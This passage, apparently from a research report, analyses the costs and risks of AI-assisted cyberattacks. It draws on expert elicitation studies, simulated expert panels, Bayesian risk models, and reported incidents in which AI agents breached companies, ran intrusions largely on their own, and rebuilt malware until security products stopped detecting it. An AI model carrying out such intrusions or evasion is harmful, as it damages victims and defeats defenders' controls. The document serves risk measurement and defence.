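An attack may cost a given attacker more or less than it cost the evaluator. Irregular points out that a sophisticated group can invest in better tools once and then pay less for each attempt, while an unskilled one may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's set-up. It recommends allowing a margin for attackers who can succeed for less money. With a tenfold margin, an evaluator would assume that the $965 network challenge might cost some attackers about $97.

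The cost of an attack also depends on which models the attacker can access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic adds safeguards against misuse to Fable and sells it to everyone, while limiting Mythos to organisations it has verified. A criminal therefore can't buy unrestricted use of the model at the list price, and has to get past the safeguards, steal someone's access or use a weaker open-weight model. Each of these raises the cost or lowers the chance of success.

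Failures can also be correlated, so that one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose a model succeeds 34 per cent of the time against 5 per cent of companies and never against the rest. Its average success rate is 1.7 per cent, the same as on the cryptography challenge. At $3.81 a run, an attacker who tries each company once will pay an average of $224 per success, but one who keeps attacking the same company will most likely never succeed, however much he spends. After seven failures, at a total cost of $27, the chance that his target is one of the vulnerable companies has dropped from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, so he would do better to try another company.

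The largest omissions are costs outside the computing bill. Someone may have to check whether the model's findings are real. Automated tools can confirm memory errors, which made up most of Anthropic's findings, but no such tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic. Carlini and colleagues had so far seen no false alarms among the memory errors reported in FFmpeg. Anthropic also pays security professionals to check reports before it sends them to the software's maintainers. An attacker can skip that step but still needs to know that the exploit works. The attacker also has to pay for infrastructure that hides their identity, and find a way to make money from the break-in.

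These costs can exceed the price of the model. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each run of the cryptography challenge at $40 an hour, each run costs another $10, and the cost per success rises from $224 to about $810. If only a quarter of successful break-ins bring in any money, the attacker spends about $3,250 for each one that does. If the price of the model fell tenfold, the total cost would fall by only 25 per cent, unless AI also took over the checking or made more victims pay.

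## Expert estimates of attack costs and of total risk

A model's computing is only part of the cost of an attack. There is little public data on other costs, such as the labour behind a state's sabotage operation, or on the number of ransomware gangs at work in a given year, so researchers ask experts to estimate them through a structured process called expert elicitation. Google DeepMind used it to estimate the cost of the phases of past attacks, and a group led by the non-profit SaferAI used it to estimate how much damage AI adds in a year.

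### The cost of each phase

To choose the basket of typical attacks whose cost they want to track, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. They selected seven types of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malicious software, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic until it stops working), interception of traffic between two parties, attacks through previously unknown flaws, and two attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

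They then asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the cost of thirteen past attacks with exceptionally high impact, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian nuclear equipment and the WannaCry ransomware. Each expert assessed two attacks. For each phase of an attack, the expert estimated how many days a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, and any other costs. Seven attacks received two independent estimates and six received one. A second expert reviewed the reasoning in every case.

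Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious tool) | 35.94% | $206,700 | 9 |
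| Delivery | 8.30% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Exploitation | 9.82% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Installation | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2 |
| Command and control | 6.40% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 17.60% | $525,000 | 5 |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks. SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through updates to widely used software, distorts the last row. Without it, the final phase's average share falls from 17.6 to 11 per cent and its average cost from $525,000 to $16,500. The two shares imply that the final phase made up about 97 per cent of the estimated cost of SolarWinds, so cheaper tools would have saved that attacker almost nothing.

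The high salary has little effect on the shares, because it raises the labour cost of every phase equally. The choice of attacks matters more, because many of the thirteen were carried out by states, which build their own tools. Criminals who rent ready-made ransomware spend much less on weaponisation, so the survey is a poor guide to their costs.

### How much a cheaper phase saves

Suppose AI makes some phases *k* times cheaper, and those phases account for a share *s* of an attack's total cost. The other phases still cost 1 − *s* of the old total, and the cheaper ones now cost *s*/*k*. The total cost therefore falls by a factor of

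1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. In the survey, weaponisation's average share of the total attack cost is 0.3594. If AI cut the cost of weaponisation tenfold, the total would fall 1.48-fold. Making weaponisation free would cut the total only 1.56-fold, and making reconnaissance free as well would cut it 2.2-fold.

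AI can cut the cost of an attack tenfold only if it lowers the cost of phases that make up at least 90 per cent of the total. In the survey, it would have to make the five most expensive phases free. If AI made phases 20 times cheaper instead of free, those phases would need to make up about 95 per cent of the total.

If the chance of success stays the same, making weaponisation free would increase the number of targets by 56 per cent on the 1/*v* curve used earlier. The tenfold growth in the earlier example required the whole attack to become ten times cheaper.

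These results use average cost shares, and calculations using total spending give different results. If the dollar figures also cover all thirteen attacks, the average attack costs $837,000, and free weaponisation would reduce that by a factor of 1.3. Leaving SolarWinds out of the final phase raises the factor to 2.7. Calculating a single saving for a basket of attacks therefore requires explicit weights, as a consumer price index does.

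An attacker who reuses a tool has less to gain from cheaper weaponisation. Suppose he spends $206,700 building the tool and another $122,000 on each victim, which is roughly what the other phases cost without SolarWinds. If he attacks one company, free weaponisation cuts his cost 2.7-fold. If he attacks ten, the tool costs $20,670 per victim, and free weaponisation cuts his total cost only 1.17-fold.

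AI could also have a larger effect than the formula implies. If a better tool costs nothing and also doubles the chance of success, the expected cost per success falls 3.1-fold instead of 1.56-fold. The formula also assumes that the attacker could have hired an expert at the going rate. If a gang cannot find one at any price, AI makes possible an attack that it previously could not attempt, and a percentage saving does not measure that gain.

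### Solve rates in place of costs

Rodriguez and colleagues propose giving each model a "cost differential score", which would rise with its potential to make attacks cheaper. For each bottleneck, evaluators would measure how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets.

The researchers did not calculate the score for any model. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that matched the bottleneck skills, allowing up to 30 commands on each. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, for a total of 11. Its success rate was 40 per cent at avoiding detection, 30 per cent at developing malicious software, 11 per cent at reconnaissance and 6 per cent at exploiting flaws.

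These rates do not give a value for *k*. A 30 per cent success rate at developing malicious software might save an attacker 30 per cent of his weaponisation costs, if the model's failures were obvious and cost him nothing. That would reduce the average attack's total cost by about 11 per cent. The same success rate might save him nothing if every working tool needs a component that the model cannot write.

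Newer models have made the Gemini results out of date, but the survey is still useful because it describes attacks without AI. The Linux exploit described earlier cost less than $1,000 to produce with Mythos Preview. If a model could do all the weaponisation for an average attack at that price, *k* would be about 200 and the total cost would fall 1.56-fold, almost exactly as much as if the phase were free. Further price cuts would then make little difference unless AI also took over other phases. But one exploit is only part of weaponisation, so the real saving may be smaller.

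### From four factors to yearly damage

SaferAI's researchers estimate the harm to victims, which the attacker's payoff leaves out. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, they define total risk as expected damage in dollars per year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They applied this to nine scenarios. In the simplest scenario, an amateur (OC1) diverts invoice payments. Small criminal groups (OC2) steal data with bought passwords or collect logins to sell. More organised gangs (OC3) extort companies by flooding their systems, or use ransomware against smaller or larger firms. State-level attackers sabotage small or large power networks (OC4) and steal weapons designs (OC5). A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general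 method.

The researchers published one scenario in full, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the number of attackers without AI, they assumed that three leading ransomware services had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each, 700 in total. Affiliates carry out attacks with the service's software and share the ransom with it. The researchers assumed that 200 of these affiliates were groups of about ten people, that 40 per cent of the groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both lock files and steal data, and that 29 per cent of those break in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

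They estimated that each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. An attempt's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Without AI, the chances at the main steps are 60 per cent for getting in, 50 per cent for running malicious code, 70 per cent for gaining higher privileges, 65 per cent for moving through the network and 80 per cent for locking the files. The overall chance is therefore about 11 per cent. About 30 per cent of victims then pay.

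At these values, ten groups would make 2,000 attempts a year, complete about 220 attacks and collect about 66 ransoms. The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying only the most likely values. In this method, a computer draws a random value for each factor from its estimated range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The resulting average accounts for the possibility that there are 40 groups instead of ten.

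SaferAI's formula has no term for what an attack costs the attacker. The researchers considered hardware and software costs and concluded that they would not limit the number of attacks. Their figures still allow a rough check on whether the gangs make money. Each group would collect between six and seven ransoms a year. If these average $100,000, as the gangs intend, each group would have about $524,000 a year after paying a fifth to the ransomware service.

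One estimate the researchers cite puts a ransomware group's costs at $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which would mean a heavy loss. But if ten members each earn $30,000 a year, a salary the researchers suggest for a Russian specialist, wages come to only $300,000 and the group makes a profit. It is therefore unclear whether a typical gang is profitable even before AI, which makes it hard to predict how many new gangs lower costs would attract, so the experts had to judge that number directly.

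### Linking test scores to risk

To estimate uplift, SaferAI's researchers linked each factor to a test of hacking skill, either Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks, or BountyBench, the test based on real bug bounties. They showed the experts a task and asked them to assume that attackers had an AI model able to solve it and every easier task. The experts then estimated, for example, how many gangs there would be.

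Because the estimates refer to tasks rather than named models, researchers can apply them to a new model by looking up its scores, and can also estimate the risk from models that do not yet exist. The estimates will go out of date more slowly than a trial of one model, but they still depend on how criminals operated when the experts made them.

Success on benchmark tasks is only loosely linked to success in real attacks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters in several scenarios. Models also do not solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent in the study had solved the tasks that the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Another reasonable rule would have given the same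 agent a different level of risk.

The researchers estimated risk at two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" level represents the models of 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it attempted. The "saturated" level represents a model that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Models that can break into Zero Energy without help are probably closer to the saturated level, so the 2025 estimates are likely too low for the end of 2026.

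### The Delphi study

The SaferAI team ran a Delphi study, which collects estimates in rounds with discussion between rounds. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of task difficulty. For each of these 50 estimates, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasoning online and revised their estimates.

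The experts covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Their estimates varied most for quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, and varied more as the tasks became harder. They varied less for probabilities, perhaps because a probability, unlike the number of gangs, cannot exceed a fixed maximum. For example, if AI made every technical step in the scenario certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise about ninefold, from 11 to 100 per cent.

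The number of gangs was hard to estimate because the experts disagreed about what keeps new ones from starting. Some argued that technical skill was not the main barrier, because a new gang also has to gain the trust of a ransomware service. LockBit, once the largest such service, had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old, freely available ransomware code and work without a service. The objection was that victims may not take an unknown gang's threats seriously.

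Experts who expected more attempts per gang pointed out that finding flaws and writing exploits takes most of a gang's time, and that AI could do much of that work. Those who expected fewer thought gangs might hold back to avoid attracting attention. In that case, cheaper attacks would raise a gang's profit without a proportional increase in victims.

They also disagreed about whether AI would raise the return per victim. A gang might use AI to find more damaging files or negotiate more persuasively. But gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford, and a larger demand may put the company out of business. Some victims also refuse to pay as a matter of policy. This disagreement matters for the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues described, because better blackmail material earns an attacker nothing from a victim who never pays.

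A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were much better than others at allowing for being wrong.

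### Simulated experts

The nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could supply. The SaferAI team therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on these simulated experts for their uplift estimates. One human expert checked all the resulting uplift estimates for implausible values.

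Both human and simulated experts covered the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated estimates of probabilities differed from the human ones by 6 per cent on average and by at most 15 per cent, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If the estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each 70 per cent too low, the estimate of total risk would be too low by a factor of about 37. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

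This does not show that the humans were right. Their average lay above the middle half of the results, which means that a few very high values pulled it up. If eight experts expected risk to double and one expected it to rise a hundredfold, the average would be nearly 13-fold. A median would not reflect the minority view, which might be correct, so both figures are worth publishing.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the humans did. Five versions of one model share the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who have worked on different attacks. Some of their estimates fell when the assumed AI became more capable, although the model's instructions stated that the more capable AI could still do everything the less capable one could.

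Simulated panels would save time and money if they were accurate. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow by 55 to 80 per cent during such a study.

*Scalable Delphi* tests simulated panels against scores on three hacking benchmarks and against two human elicitation studies. The benchmark scores are known, so the panels' predictions can be checked, but a panel that predicts them well may still be wrong about how many criminals will change their behaviour. Agreement with human experts is also a limited check, because no one knows how accurate the experts are.

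### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

SaferAI's researchers estimate volume uplift (more attempts), target uplift (larger or better-defended victims) and efficacy uplift (the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it). They give no formula for target uplift.

Total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with 2025-level AI, and rose further at the saturated level. Amateur invoice fraud had the largest proportional increase, and the simulated experts expected AI to help write personal messages and gather information about victims in that scenario. The estimates did not show that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

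Efficacy also rose in seven scenarios, but not in state espionage or data theft by small groups. Volume rose most in the invoice fraud and data theft scenarios. For data theft, AI was thus estimated to produce many more attempts without making each one more likely to work.

None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all the scenarios. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure to limit the number of attempts. If they are right, cheap computing alone will not let gangs keep increasing their attacks indefinitely.

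The researchers looked for target uplift by comparing ransomware attacks on smaller and larger companies, and found no clear sign of it. The estimated number of gangs attacking large companies barely changed, while the number attacking smaller ones grew. The growth is consistent with the break-even argument, in which cheaper attacks make poorer victims worth attacking, but target uplift includes only moves towards larger or harder targets. The study did not model ransomware against companies with fewer than 75 employees, so it could not show whether gangs would start attacking them.

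In the two sabotage scenarios, the number of attackers targeting large power networks grew faster with more capable AI than the number targeting small ones, which may be target uplift. But successful attacks on large networks increased less than those on small ones, so more attackers may try a harder target without being able to damage it.

A ratio cannot measure uplift for an attack that nobody has yet attempted, because the baseline is zero. This would apply to amateur attacks on nuclear facilities if none occur today. The researchers acknowledge that in such cases experts would have to estimate the absolute number of attacks, which is harder than judging how much an existing number might change.

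### Why some risk estimates fell

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated total risk was lower with 2025-level AI than without it. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but attackers could stop using a tool they found unhelpful, so it is a weak reason to expect a lasting fall in risk.

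The researchers identified another cause in the way the estimates were combined. Many baseline ranges are lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. For most quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline number of gangs has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40. The average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 7 and 13, the average falls to 10, a drop of 26 per cent, although the expert expected no change. If three factors each fell by this proportion, total risk would fall by about 59 per cent.

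This problem probably affected some of the other seven scenarios too, where real increases could have hidden it, so their uplift estimates may be too low. One remedy would be to ask experts for the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, and apply that ratio to the whole baseline range. An expert who expected no change would then answer 1, and the average would stay the same.

### What the estimates can support

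The SaferAI team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It considers them more useful for comparisons, such as judging which risks deserve attention first. Even comparisons need care, because narrowing the ranges could turn a small increase into a decrease. Large differences that appear in both human and simulated estimates are safer to rely on, but only one scenario has both kinds of estimate.

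The researchers assumed that every attacker in a scenario has full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, which pushes the estimates upwards. Suppose AI would quadruple the damage each attacker does, but only one attacker in five can get past its safeguards. Total damage would then rise to 1.6 times its original level, instead of four times. The researchers suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

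Experts can estimate risks that trials and benchmarks cannot measure. Nobody can recruit the world's best state hackers for an experiment, or test a model that does not exist yet. Publishing each factor separately also lets a critic dispute a particular number, such as the 200 ransomware groups, and recalculate the result. However, experts may agree on a wrong number because they all rely on the same incomplete reports. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and many victims conceal successful attacks, so the data needed to check the estimates is often missing.

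### Later work with Bayesian networks

SaferAI's model is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables leading into it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using larger networks to decide when AI risk has become unacceptable. They argue that such networks can combine test scores, incident data and expert opinion, and can update the result as evidence arrives.

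Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can write phishing messages as well as a professional. A test gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time for models that can, and 30 per cent of the time for models that cannot. After a positive result, the network updates the probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40 per cent, and recalculates every variable that depends on it, such as the expected number of successful attacks.

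The Berkeley group illustrates the approach with phishing. The variables in its network include message quality, how well attackers can choose and research their victims, how much of the work they can automate, and the number of attacks. The researchers do not propose a definitive threshold. They also want to use the network to work backwards from an unacceptable outcome to the capabilities that most likely led to it. SaferAI's simpler network cannot be used this way in general, because its designers included only the connections needed to calculate the chance of a complete attack.

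Researchers have to specify more probabilities for a larger network. If a variable has four possible states and depends on three others with four states each, they have to specify probabilities for all 64 combinations of inputs. Where there is no data, experts supply those probabilities, so the network organises their judgements but still depends on them. The Berkeley researchers also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase demand for their products.

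Even plentiful data can be hard to interpret. The Berkeley group cites an industry body's counts of 274,681 phishing attacks in one quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. The number roughly quadrupled, but the first count predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes. An expert who attributed the whole rise to AI would overstate the uplift.

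Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by giving it only the information available before a known AI-assisted attack and checking whether it would have predicted the attack. One success would prove little, since a network that always predicts disaster would also pass. Researchers would need to record many forecasts in advance, including forecasts of attacks that never happen, and compare the probabilities with the outcomes.

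The nuclear industry's methods inspired much of this work, but the industry had an easier problem. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a severe accident from the chances of smaller failures, such as those of individual components. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail. Engineers have no such list of failures for general-purpose AI, and human attackers change their methods when a defence works. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts and has authors from both Berkeley and SaferAI, reports no consensus on the best way to model AI risk and lists validation among the unsolved problems.

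## What real attackers have done, spent and earned

A test score or an expert's estimate is useful for safety decisions only if it helps predict real attacks. The record of those attacks is incomplete, because attackers conceal their spending and many victims their losses. Since 2025, however, it has included campaigns that AI models ran largely by themselves, and researchers have estimated the cost of one.

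### A campaign with a known price

On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to work on breaking into websites. Most of the sites belonged to online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, according to Colliander (2026) in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that the campaign came to light because the hacker had accidentally left the software that ran the agents exposed to the internet, where Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched it work.

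Over the next few weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The tokens cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per breach, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026).

The hacker spent about $4.20 per website and succeeded against about 8 per cent of them. An evaluator who ran the same agents against ten of these websites would have had a 42 per cent chance of seeing no successes.

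The price is well below the costs measured in tests, such as $965 for Irregular's network challenge. One reason is that this hacker could try 1,200 websites and keep whichever were weak, while an evaluator fixes the task in advance. Breaking into a shop's website is also usually easier than taking over a company's internal network.

Nobody has published what the hacker earned, and Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. If one breach in 20 brought in money, each would have to yield at least $1,000 to cover the tokens, not counting the hacker's time and equipment. The campaign therefore shows that break-ins have become cheap, but whether it made a profit is unknown.

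Fagerland found about two dozen malicious installations of the same software. He could find only those whose owners had left them exposed, so the true number is probably higher, and more careful hackers may get different results. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a similar campaign that the security company Check Point investigated. The campaign's agents produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets, and the attacker gave no instructions after the initial set-up. Its cost per success is unknown without the number of breaches and the computing bill.

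### Threat reports from AI developers

AI developers can observe some attacks directly because the attackers use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table combines some of these with two earlier cases Anthropic reported in August and November 2025.

| Operation | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached | Money |
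|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by one criminal, 2025 | At least 17 | At least 17 | Some demands above $500,000 |
| Suspected Chinese state espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A small number | None sought |
| Political campaign by one hacktivist, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | None reported |
| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | About 50 | At least 3 | None reported |
| Attacks on AI companies by a Russian-speaking criminal, 2026 | About 30 in four days | Not stated | $1.5 million to $2.5 million sought for an earlier theft |

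Anthropic estimated that its Claude model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. The 2026 report describes AI agents doing "nearly all of the work" in one large data theft, but gives no such percentages. The thieves, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, broke into a software company and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers.

The hacktivist, who attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks, broke into a third of the targets, compared with 8 per cent in the campaign against online shops. Someone who wants particular victims may keep trying after a failure, while a criminal with a long list can move on. A single success rate for "AI-run attacks" would combine these two different kinds of attacker.

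These reports are a poor guide to the average attack. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases. A developer also sees only what happens on its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. The companies also have an interest in how the cases look, because a disrupted attack makes the model seem capable and its developer seem vigilant.

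Even so, the developers' accounts changed within about a year. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025). In May 2026, Google described the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their mistakes probably interfered. The exploit would have counted as a success in a capability test, although it may have harmed nobody.

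In November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first intrusion that AI carried out with no human involvement at any stage. The system monitored security updates to popular software, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and attacked organisations that had not yet installed the update (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Whether this was the first case depends on how much human involvement is allowed, since NorForge had described agents completing intrusions by themselves a month earlier. Google's analysts also found that such tools leave conspicuous traces, so a well-staffed defender might catch them more easily than a human intruder.

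### The work that attackers give to AI

The broadest study of ordinary misuse, by Guru and colleagues, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent of the accounts were used to develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent were used to move between machines inside a victim's network. Simulated networks such as "The Last Ones" therefore test a skill that few of these attackers used AI for.

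The pattern resembles a finding in the cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which preparing the malicious tool was on average the most expensive phase. Attackers may be using AI where it saves them the most. However, models may just be better at writing code than at working inside a live network. Anthropic's investigators also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, which may have skewed the pattern.

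Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, which combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The researchers stress that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. This fits the economic argument that AI lets people carry out attacks without the scarce skills they once required.

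Anthropic argues that automation reduces the labour and skill each campaign needs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". The case studies support the claim about labour and skill, since single operators handled dozens of victims. But they include no figures for what the attackers spent or how much the victims were worth, so the claim about marginal targets remains an interpretation.

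The security company ReliaQuest similarly concluded from incidents it reviewed that AI had not fundamentally changed how intruders work (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*). None of the operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique either. Measuring only new abilities would therefore miss much of what these investigators describe.

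### Stolen computing and cheaper evasion

Some attackers do not pay for AI. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole access keys for AI services from their victims and ran further attacks on one victim's account for about three weeks. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. An estimate based on a developer's list prices would overstate these attackers' costs.

Using stolen access still has an opportunity cost, because the thief could sell it instead. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which brokers buy stolen keys and pass them on to fraudulent resellers. If a key that provides $1,000 of computing sells for $100, using it costs the thief the $100 he could have earned. An evaluator could use such resale prices to estimate what AI costs a criminal.

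Anthropic's report also suggests that AI reduces the time attackers lose when their tools are detected. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. Previously, specialists would have had to spend time on a replacement after a new detection rule, and tests without defenders cannot measure this saving.

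People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money. This is consistent with Herley's argument that cashing out limits criminals more than breaking in does, although criminals may also do these tasks themselves because they do not trust an agent with them.

### What attackers earned

Threat reports contain much less about attackers' income than about their targets. The $1.5 million to $2.5 million in the table is what a criminal sought for 26 gigabytes of stolen data, and Anthropic does not report that anyone paid. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also infiltrated and extorted.

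In October 2026, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent customers' money. Forlini reports that the attack affected 1.4 per cent of users and that some lost as much as $1,700. The attackers may have gained much less than the victims lost.

There is some evidence that AI can raise the return per victim. In the extortion case from August 2025, Anthropic found that the criminal had used Claude to analyse victims' financial records and decide how much to demand. This resembles the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues predicted. However, a larger demand doesn't necessarily lead to a larger payment, and a year later Anthropic judged that payoffs had largely stayed the same.

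IBM estimates each year what data breaches cost the organisations that suffer them. In its 2026 report, one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, a 56 per cent increase on the previous year. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with a global average of $4.99 million. AI may not have caused this difference, because attackers who use AI may choose larger companies, and investigators may look harder for signs of AI after an expensive breach.

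If cheaper attacks lead attackers to target poorer victims, the average loss should eventually fall, even if total losses rise. IBM's average might not show this fall if few small firms take part in its research. IBM also sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about expensive attacks.

### Phishing after ChatGPT

Phishing is the oldest real-world test of the two kinds of measure. Anyone judging by tests of how well language models write would have expected attacks to surge after ChatGPT's release.

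Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no such surge in complaints to the FBI in 2023. Their other data series, from an industry body called the Anti-Phishing Working Group, rose gradually until March 2023, fell suddenly after the free domain service Freenom closed, and then stayed roughly stable.

The closure works as a natural experiment because attackers kept their language models but lost a supply of free addresses. Recorded phishing fell, which supports the inference that writing was not what limited phishing.

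More recent counts are consistent with this. The working group recorded about 1.6 million attacks in the first quarter of 2023, just before the drop. Jackson and colleagues cite a quarterly count from 2025 of about 1.13 million, which is 30 per cent lower, even though language models had improved greatly in between.

The working group counts phishing websites, not victims. When addresses are free, an attacker can put up many short-lived sites for a single campaign, so the closure may have reduced the number of sites more than it reduced the harm. The FBI's figures include only frauds that victims notice and report. Neither count would show whether better writing had deceived a larger share of recipients or brought in more money from each one.

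Lukošiūtė and Swanda also suggest that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. In the Nigerian scam paper discussed earlier, Herley argues that some fraudsters write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincingly would help them little. This explanation fits scams that need a long correspondence with each victim better than it fits password theft, where an extra reply takes the thief almost no work.

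The argument from 2023 may not apply to agents. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI to choose and register website addresses, set up the servers behind them, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. Agents can therefore do much of the work that a chatbot left to people, although someone still has to pay for the addresses. ReliaQuest now lists phishing "at industrial scale" among the main uses of AI, but gives no figures for how much phishing has grown.

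### Ransomware payments and victims

If attacks become cheaper, the number of ransomware victims should rise, the typical victim should be smaller, and the typical payment should fall. Total payments could rise or fall. For example, if gangs go from collecting an average of $800,000 from 1,000 companies to collecting $200,000 each from 3,000 smaller ones, the number of paying victims triples but total payments fall from $800 million to $600 million.

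Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Most of the agents discussed here came later, so the fall is evidence only about the effect of chatbots. Police action against large gangs and a growing refusal to pay could have outweighed any help from AI. Chainalysis can count only payments to accounts it has linked to criminals, so it revises old totals upwards as it identifies more of these accounts.

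Other sources have better data on the number and size of victims, but each is biased. Security companies count the names that gangs post on their websites to pressure victims. Victims that pay quickly may never appear there, and gangs sometimes invent victims or repeat old ones. Firms that negotiate with gangs, such as Coveware, know exactly what their clients paid, but small companies may not be able to afford a negotiator. Both sources could therefore miss many of the small victims we would expect if the cost argument is right.

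### Exploitation times and zero-days

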